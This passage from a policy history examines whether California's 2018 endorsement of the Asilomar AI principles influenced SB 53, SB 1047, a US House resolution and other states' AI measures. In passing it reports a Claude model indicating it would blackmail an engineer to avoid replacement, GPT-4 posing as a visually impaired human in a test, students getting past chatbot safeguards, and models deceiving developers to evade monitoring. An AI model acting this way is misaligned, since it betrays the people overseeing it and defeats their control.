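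Wiener used SB 53 to turn many, but not all, of these recommendations into law. According to committee staff, legislators made concessions to opponents in the final weeks by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The experts had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size.

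When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a way to build public trust in AI while encouraging innovation, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

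### Where officials mentioned the resolution

The one clear citation of the resolution is in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on April 2, 2024. In a section on frameworks for responsible AI, staff described the Asilomar conference and wrote that the Legislature had "added the State of California" to the list of endorsers. They summarised the principles, adding emphasis to the point that AI's risks are potentially catastrophic or existential, and listed ACR 215 under prior legislation.

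Earlier officials had avoided or overlooked this part of the resolution, which now seems its most unusual, so almost six years passed before someone in the Legislature cited ACR 215 for it. Even then, the summary omitted principles 22 and 23, on self-improving systems and superintelligence.

On the four-level scale of effects, this is a citation and no more. Wiener had already written the bill, and none of his statements in the analysis refers to the resolution or the principles. Staff also cited many other texts, including:

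- the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency
- the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights
- FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models
- the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI
- safety commitments that seven AI companies had made to the White House.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had dismissed the dangers addressed by SB 1047 as "imagined threats." Staff could have made more of the resolution by replying that the Legislature had already officially taken such dangers seriously. They relied instead on the extinction statement and on support for the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers. This was probably the better argument, since legislators' opinions in 2018 were not evidence about the technology.

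The analysis also suggests that staff were not closely tracking the Legislature's AI resolutions. They didn't mention ACR 96, Hoover's copy of ACR 215, although it was then pending before their committee. They listed SCR 17 as pending in the Assembly seven months after it had been adopted and filed.

Neither "Asilomar" nor "ACR 215" appears in the other main documents:

- **The final text of SB 1047.** Developers would have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as NIST and the US AI Safety Institute.
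- **The final text of SB 53.** The Legislature credits the governor's experts with "sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence", and also cites testimony from its own hearings.
- **The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 from September 2025.** Staff wrote that the bill drew inspiration from SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the expert report.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for senators' final vote, lists only SB 1047 under related and prior legislation. Senators would not have learned from that list that the Legislature had taken a position on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018.

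The evidence on the veto message and the expert report is less complete. Staff and supporters of SB 53 quoted both documents at length, and none of the quoted passages mentions the resolution or the principles, though there may be a passing reference elsewhere. But the experts do not seem to have been looking for earlier state positions to build on, since CalMatters noted that their draft did not mention even the state's own 2023 and 2024 reports on generative AI.

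### Four principles and SB 53

Principles 6, 7, 21 and 22 are closest in subject to SB 53. The table shows what the Legislature turned into duties, most of which apply only to large developers.

| Principle | Nearest duties in SB 53 | No counterpart in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (Safety): systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, verifiably so where feasible | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year; describe how the company secures unreleased models | A level of safety that models must reach; independent verification |
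| 7 (Failure Transparency): people should be able to find out why a system caused harm | Report certain serious incidents to the state, with a short description | An explanation of the cause; access to the report for victims |
| 21 (Risks): planning and mitigation must be commensurate with the expected impact of risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones | Describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks; summarise the assessments for each new model | Existential risk as a separate category; a requirement to match effort to expected impact |
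| 22 (Recursive Self-Improvement): systems designed to improve or copy themselves must be subject to strict safety and control measures | Describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally; send the state summaries of its assessments | Any mention of self-improvement or self-copying; any specific control measure |

**Safety (6).** SB 1047 was much closer to this principle than SB 53 because it combined a duty of reasonable care with annual audits. SB 53 relies on disclosure. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with what it has published, but they have no right to test its models. The law does require companies to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, which may embarrass a company that uses none.

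**Failure transparency (7).** A company reporting an incident must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company does not have to explain why the incident happened. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised and aggregated information. Someone injured in an incident might therefore not learn the cause even if the company fully complied.

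In another respect, SB 53 is stronger than principle 7, because some of its duties apply before any harm occurs. Companies must publish information about each new model by the time they release it. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. (Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.)

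**Risks (21).** The Legislature defined "catastrophic" numerically, which the Asilomar participants had not attempted. The threshold is low by their standards, since an incident that seriously injured 51 people would qualify. SB 53 requires no more planning for human extinction than for an incident of that size. The nearest equivalent to the principle's word "commensurate" is a finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but developers can't be fined for ignoring a finding.

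The definition also covers only a "foreseeable and material risk", and the Legislature did not say how probable a risk must be to count as material. A developer could therefore argue that SB 53 did not require it to assess a very small chance of extinction, although the stricter reading of principle 21 would require a large effort to prevent it. A court might reject that argument because of the scale of the harm.

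**Recursive self-improvement (22).** SB 53 could apply indirectly. A company that used one model to design its successor would be using the model internally, so its framework should cover any resulting catastrophic risk, including the risk that the model would circumvent oversight. The company would also have to send summaries of its risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But the summaries are confidential, and SB 53 has no rules specific to using a model to design a more capable one.

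SB 1047 would have addressed this more directly by requiring developers to describe in detail how their tests addressed the possibility that someone could use a model to create another covered model in a way that might cause critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that SB 53 at least require developers to disclose whether they had this ability, according to its staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final law does not require that disclosure. On this subject, California's binding law is further from the principle than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

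In September 2025, staff told legislators that a sufficiently advanced AI could be given the task of creating its own successor, and that technological development might then become "exponential and self-sustaining". The staff did not connect this to principle 22 or to any provision of the bill.

Recursive self-improvement had become a much more prominent subject by 2026. In September, the Future of Life Institute called for immediate limits on AI companies' use of it, and in November the institute publicised criticism of Anthropic for pursuing it. It is unclear whether the California Legislature amended SB 53 that year or adopted any separate measure on self-improving AI.

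SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The required review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk or developers' duties, so it seems unlikely to lead to rules on self-improvement unless legislators go further.

### Other explanations for the overlap

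The Legislature's endorsement of the principles may not explain SB 53's resemblance to them. Many people were worried about the same dangers, and the most important parts of the law have better documented origins. The threshold of 10^26 operations was already in SB 1047, and Judiciary Committee staff noted that it matched President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The expert report recommended incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, and the Legislature found that not all of them were reporting consistently enough. The Asilomar principles contain no computing threshold, reporting deadline or penalty, so the drafters had to look elsewhere for these.

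**Newer models** are probably the main reason California legislated when it did. The Legislature had supported principle 21 for more than five years before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 only 11 months earlier. By 2025, staff could give members examples that did not exist in 2018:

- In a test, GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website, and claimed to be a human with impaired vision.
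- Students at MIT got around chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, had identified four potential pandemic pathogens.
- In an experiment by Anthropic, a Claude model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

Some of these examples showed more about real-world danger than others, and staff acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the risk from rogue or deceptive AI. The examples still gave legislators a reason to act that did not depend on a list of principles.

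Federal and foreign texts made such a law easier to write and defend. Staff argued that SB 1047's safeguards resembled those the companies had already promised the White House, including security testing before release. For SB 53, they could point to the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. A bill modelled on existing rules and promises must have looked less radical than one based on principles from a 2017 conference.

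The resolution is harder to separate from the work of advocates who also backed the later bills. FLI supported both of Wiener's bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, as it had ACR 215, but sponsored neither. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The last two also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project.

FLI tried to influence the details of SB 1047. In a letter that Judiciary Committee staff quoted, it recommended either audits by a new state office or mandatory audits by independent third parties. The March 2024 version required neither, but the final bill required annual third-party audits. FLI may deserve some credit for this, though staff had suggested much the same in their analysis. It had less success asking legislators to remove the $500 million threshold for damage from cyberattacks and autonomous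 crimes. The letter is a much more plausible influence on the bill than ACR 215 is, because FLI proposed changes to particular clauses.

Individual researchers are another possible link. Bengio, who had been at Asilomar, endorsed SB 1047. He was on the programme for a May 2025 hearing on catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025). He also led the *International AI Safety Report*, a major source for the staff analysis of SB 53. If ideas from Asilomar reached the law, they more likely came through people like Bengio than through the resolution, and they could have done so even without the Legislature's vote on the principles.

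FLI's public statements also suggest that it didn't think the resolution still carried much weight in Sacramento. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, FLI co-founder Aguirre (2024) argued that the bill would only have held the largest companies to their voluntary commitments. He didn't mention that the Legislature had endorsed FLI's principles. A year later, in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, FLI's head of US policy, Kleinman (2025), welcomed SB 53 as a sign that lawmakers had "finally begun establishing basic protections". FLI may have cited ACR 215 in private meetings, but the veto was an obvious time to bring it up publicly.

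The Little Hoover Commission, which had cited the principles in 2018, was a registered supporter of SB 53 by September 2025. This suggests that it also saw a need for binding rules on frontier AI.

California would very probably have passed a law much like SB 53 without ACR 215. The strongest argument that the resolution had some influence is that it made catastrophic risk a slightly more respectable subject in the Legislature. That is possible, but of these documents, only the Judiciary Committee's analysis gives it any support.

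### What the resolution's supporters did later

If support for ACR 215 reflected a firm commitment, its supporters should have been more likely than other legislators to back later AI safety laws. This is very hard to test because almost everyone in both houses supported the resolution. Wiener was a senator at the time and very probably voted for it, but so did many colleagues who never wrote a bill on AI.

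The few available comparisons don't suggest a pattern. Two people who had not clearly endorsed the resolution when they had the chance later supported binding bills:

- Henry Stern did not vote on ACR 215 in the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2018. He was a coauthor of SB 1047, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.
- Steven Choi did not coauthor ACR 215 when he was in the Assembly. As a senator, he voted for SB 53 in May 2025.

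Monique Limón, who had coauthored the resolution, had no recorded vote when the Senate passed SB 53 37–0 in May 2025. She may have been absent. The Senate was voting on an earlier version of the bill, so Choi's vote does not show that he supported the final one.

Some coauthors of ACR 215 later voted for binding rules. Jesse Gabriel and Brian Maienschein were among the 48 Assembly members who voted for SB 1047 in August 2024. Jacqui Irwin voted for SB 53 the following year, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. She had also written AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. These votes are consistent with the resolution, but all three members were Democrats voting for a Democratic senator's bills, and Irwin already had an interest in regulating AI.

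Rob Bonta, another coauthor, was California's Attorney General when SB 53 became law, so his office became responsible for enforcing it. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties. This gave Bonta more power over frontier AI companies than ACR 215 gave anyone, but it came with the job and is not evidence of Bonta's views. (The "Bonta" in the Assembly votes on both bills is Mia Bonta.)

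Kiley and Jay Obernolte, a Republican coauthor, had left for the US House of Representatives by 2024 and could not vote on either bill. Kiley was on the House Judiciary Committee when, 11 days before Newsom signed SB 53, one of its subcommittees held a hearing on whether the country needed a national AI strategy or "Californication" (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2025). The hearing's title suggests some hostility to California's approach, though Kiley may not have shared it.

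A politician's support for ACR 215 would be weak evidence of their position on federal limits on state AI laws, because none of the 23 principles specifies which level of government should regulate AI. Someone who endorses all of them could consistently want Congress to override SB 53 or want every state to copy it.

The final votes on SB 53 show that the bill was much harder to agree on than the resolution's principles. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Several business groups still opposed the bill or demanded amendments after legislators removed the audits and cut the penalties.

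## Whether Congress or other legislatures took up the principles

No legislature outside California is known to have endorsed the Asilomar principles or cited ACR 215. The closest candidate is House Resolution 153, which Representatives Brenda Lawrence of Michigan and Ro Khanna of California introduced in Congress in February 2019, six months after California's final vote on ACR 215. The two resolutions have much in common, and FLI endorsed both, but HR 153 mentions neither the principles nor California.

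General web searches for legislation that names the principles find only Californian measures. They could easily miss a bill in another state's database or a sentence in a foreign parliament's committee report, but they are less likely to miss a second full endorsement, because FLI would have had good reason to publicise it. A passing reference abroad would be poor evidence of California's influence, since anyone could read the principles on FLI's website from early 2017.

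### House Resolution 153

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Supporting the development of guidelines for ethical development of artificial intelligence* (2019) is about a page long. It would have expressed the opinion of one chamber of Congress and, like ACR 215, would not have been law. California's legislators endorsed a finished list, while Lawrence and Khanna asked the House to support the development of guidelines that nobody had yet written. They set out ten aims for the guidelines but did not say who should draft them.

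| Aim in House Resolution 153 | Closest Asilomar principle |
|---|---|
| 1. Engagement among industry, government, academia and civil society | 3 (Science-Policy Link) |
| 2. Transparency and explainability | 7 and 8 (on transparency) |
| 3. Empowering women and underrepresented or marginalised groups | None |
| 4. Privacy and protection of personal data | 12 and 13 (on privacy) |
| 5. Opportunities for meaningful work and a livelihood | None |
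| 6. Accountability and oversight for all automated decisions | 8 and 9, in part |
| 7. Lifelong learning in science, technology and the humanities | None |
| 8. Fair access to technological services and benefits | 14 and 15 (on sharing benefits) |
| 9. Interdisciplinary research on safe and beneficial AI | 1 and 2 (on research) |
| 10. Safety, security and control of AI "now and in the future" | 6 and 16, and 22 in part |

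Seven of the ten aims have a rough equivalent among the principles, about what one would expect of any two AI ethics lists from these years. The other three fit Lawrence's own reasons for acting. In *Lawmakers introduce House resolution on ethical AI*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Lawrence said that Detroit had a workforce participation rate of 53.4% and very poor internet access, and that advances in technology were "helping the few and not the many". The resolution does not mention an arms race, existential risk, self-improving systems or superintelligence.

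The recitals of the California and House texts are similar. Both begin with AI's growing abilities, including image and speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, then predict upheaval in a list of industries, and go on to AI's benefits and the need to develop it safely. All five industries that California named (healthcare, law, finance, manufacturing and education) are among the eight in the House text. The texts also share some unusual vocabulary. California wanted AI's "consonance with human values", and the House guidelines were to be "consonant with" the ten aims.

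These similarities could be a coincidence, because many documents on AI opened in much the same way. But it is quite possible that someone working on the House text had read ACR 215, or that FLI advised on both. Khanna represented part of California, and the Little Hoover Commission had recommended looking at his privacy principles in the same 2018 report that described ACR 215. If there was a link, it affected only the introduction. The only outside framework in the House recitals is the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence, a commitment by G7 leaders.

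FLI is known to have been involved in House Resolution 153 only from the day it was introduced. *House Resolution Calls for Ethical Development of AI*, a report from the government technology news service MeriTalk, lists FLI as an endorser along with IBM, Facebook and BSA, a software industry group. FLI said it strongly supported the call for guidelines, "especially as it relates to the safety, security, and control of AI systems", which is the tenth aim. The quoted statement doesn't mention the Asilomar principles or California. But FLI had called California's endorsement historic only six months earlier, and telling members of Congress about it would have been an obvious way to use it.

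The Intercept (2019) criticised the measure's endorsements from industry, comparing it to a resolution in favour of a clean environment enthusiastically endorsed by ExxonMobil and the American Coal Council. It also noted that Khanna represented Silicon Valley and objected to the vague terms. Critics of the Asilomar principles have also complained of vagueness and industry influence.

LegiScan's *US HR153* (2019) shows that the House referred House Resolution 153 to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology the day it was introduced, and that it died there. All nine of its supporters in the House were Democrats, whereas nearly a third of the legislators who authored or coauthored ACR 215 were Republicans.

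### The principles that the House did support

In 2020, the House adopted House Resolution 1250, a bipartisan measure expressing its view of the principles that should guide a national AI strategy. LegiScan's *US HR1250* (2020) misleadingly labels the measure "Dead". The text there is the engrossed version, which is the one the House approved, and the last action, on December 8, 2020, was a routine step the House takes after adopting a measure.

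One of the findings in the copy published by GovInfo, the federal government's document service, cites the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that includes the United States. Those principles, adopted in May 2019, include inclusive growth, sustainable development and human-centred values. Another finding lists the Trump administration's work on AI, including a 2019 executive order and 2020 guidance on regulating AI applications. It is unclear whether any other part of the resolution refers to Asilomar.

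The OECD's AI principles did not exist when California endorsed the Asilomar principles. By the end of 2020, members of Congress who wanted to support a set of AI principles could choose one that governments had negotiated, so they had less reason to consider one from a private conference.

### Commissions in Vermont, New York and Alabama

Several states set up bodies to study AI at about the time California's legislators were trying to create one. None of those bodies' reports is known to mention ACR 215, although the report by California's Little Hoover Commission did.

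**Vermont** already had a task force by November 2018, so ACR 215 is unlikely to have prompted it. According to the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to the use and oversight of artificial intelligence* (2022), the governor approved a law on state government's own use of AI on May 24, 2022. California's 2019 bills on much the same subject had failed. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 594, and AB 459 never reached a vote of the full Assembly.

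**New York** created a temporary commission to investigate how to regulate AI, robotics and automation. Senator Diane Savino introduced the measure, the New York State Senate's *An act creating a temporary state commission* (2019), in February 2019. It is unclear whether the commission published a report. A later bill, which AGORA marks as defunct, would have set up a similar commission with a report due by the end of 2024. This suggests that at least one legislator thought the work still needed doing. That commission would have considered who is liable when AI is involved in breaking the law, and whether to restrict AI in weapons. The question about weapons is close to principle 18, on an arms race in autonomous weapons, but by then it was a common concern.

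Alabama's legislature also addressed AI through a resolution, *Establishing the Alabama Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2019). Its stated reasons included improving residents' lives and investing in self-driving cars, industrial robots and software for diagnosing disease. Legislators also wanted the United States to keep its global lead so that people would develop the technology in line with the nation's values, whereas the Asilomar participants had written of human values. The resolution created a commission, a practical result that ACR 215 lacked.

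### Hawaii, Washington and later measures

In 2023 Hawaii's legislators considered a concurrent resolution, the same type of measure as ACR 215. The Hawaii State Senate's *Urging Congress to Begin a Discussion Considering the Benefits and Risks* (2023) describes machines as becoming "smarter and more autonomous" and names job losses from automation as one of the most significant dangers. It asks Congress to begin a discussion but does not mention that California's legislature had taken a position on AI's risks five years earlier, and it is unclear whether the drafters knew.

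Washington State provides the best evidence of what other states wanted from a list of principles. In December 2025 a task force under the state's attorney general recommended that Washington adopt principles for ethical and trustworthy AI as "the guiding policy framework" for developing, deploying and using the technology. This is very close to the purpose of ACR 215. But the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Interim Report* (2025) recommends the principles that NIST, the federal standards agency, published in January 2023. This is the first recommendation in its summary.

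Two other measures address dangers closer to those in the last five Asilomar principles. New York's RAISE Act covers the safety of frontier models, and members of Congress introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Neither is known to cite ACR 215. The federal bill also differs from principle 23, which sets conditions for developing superintelligence but does not prohibit it.

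### How FLI used the endorsement

In its 2018 announcement, the Future of Life Institute encouraged "other governmental bodies to support the 23 principles". It called the principles the most widely adopted effort of their kind and wrote that the California Legislature had joined the list of endorsers.

In their 2024 analysis of SB 1047, staff of California's Senate Judiciary Committee used nearly the same words, writing that the Legislature had "added the State of California" to the endorsers. They may have taken the phrase from FLI. If so, they got some of their information about the resolution from the organisation whose principles it endorsed, as the Little Hoover Commission had done when it cited FLI's web page.

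FLI seems to have made little use of California's endorsement elsewhere. It did not mention the endorsement in its 2023 pause letter or its statement on the veto of SB 1047, but may have cited it in submissions to other governments.

By 2026 FLI was asking state and federal officials for action that did not require another legislature to endorse the principles. In late February, FLI's Max Tegmark urged lawmakers to write popular limits on AI into law. In March, Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's agencies to work with FLI on a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI, with a focus on companion apps.

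### Why the resolution did not spread

The lack of a model bill is a weak explanation. Another state could have used ACR 215 as a model and changed a few words, as Josh Hoover did in California in 2023.

A more likely reason is that nobody worked to persuade other legislatures. FLI's encouragement was one sentence in an announcement, with no sign of an organised campaign behind it. The Legislature did not help, because its only instruction was to send copies of the resolution to Kiley. A joint resolution would have sent copies to California's members of Congress, including Khanna. Kiley and another supporter, Jay Obernolte, later became members of Congress, but neither is known to have proposed a federal version.

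FLI also had competitors, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group that responded to House Resolution 153 by promoting its own list, the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence. EPIC's *Representatives Lawrence and Khana Introduce Resolution on AI Policy* (2019) presented the guidelines as a basis for legislation and reported endorsements from more than 250 experts and 60 organisations in 40 countries. EPIC had already urged lawmakers to appoint supporters of the guidelines to an AI commission. Its request to legislators was more specific than FLI's, although FLI had more famous signatories.

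Official lists were probably stronger competition for the Asilomar principles. Lawrence and Khanna cited a G7 text, the House cited the OECD's principles in the resolution it adopted, Washington state's task force chose NIST's, and California legislators turned to a White House document in 2023. A legislator who endorses a government's principles doesn't have to explain who was invited to the Asilomar conference or who paid for it. Official lists also tend to concentrate on present uses of AI, which state governments already have some power to regulate.

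Few legislators outside California probably ever considered the list. Those who had heard of ACR 215 would have seen little practical benefit in copying it, since by the end of 2019 every California bill that might have built on it had failed. It seems less likely that legislators were put off because they found principles 19 to 23 too speculative. There is no direct evidence of this, and members of both parties in California accepted those principles without a recorded vote against them.
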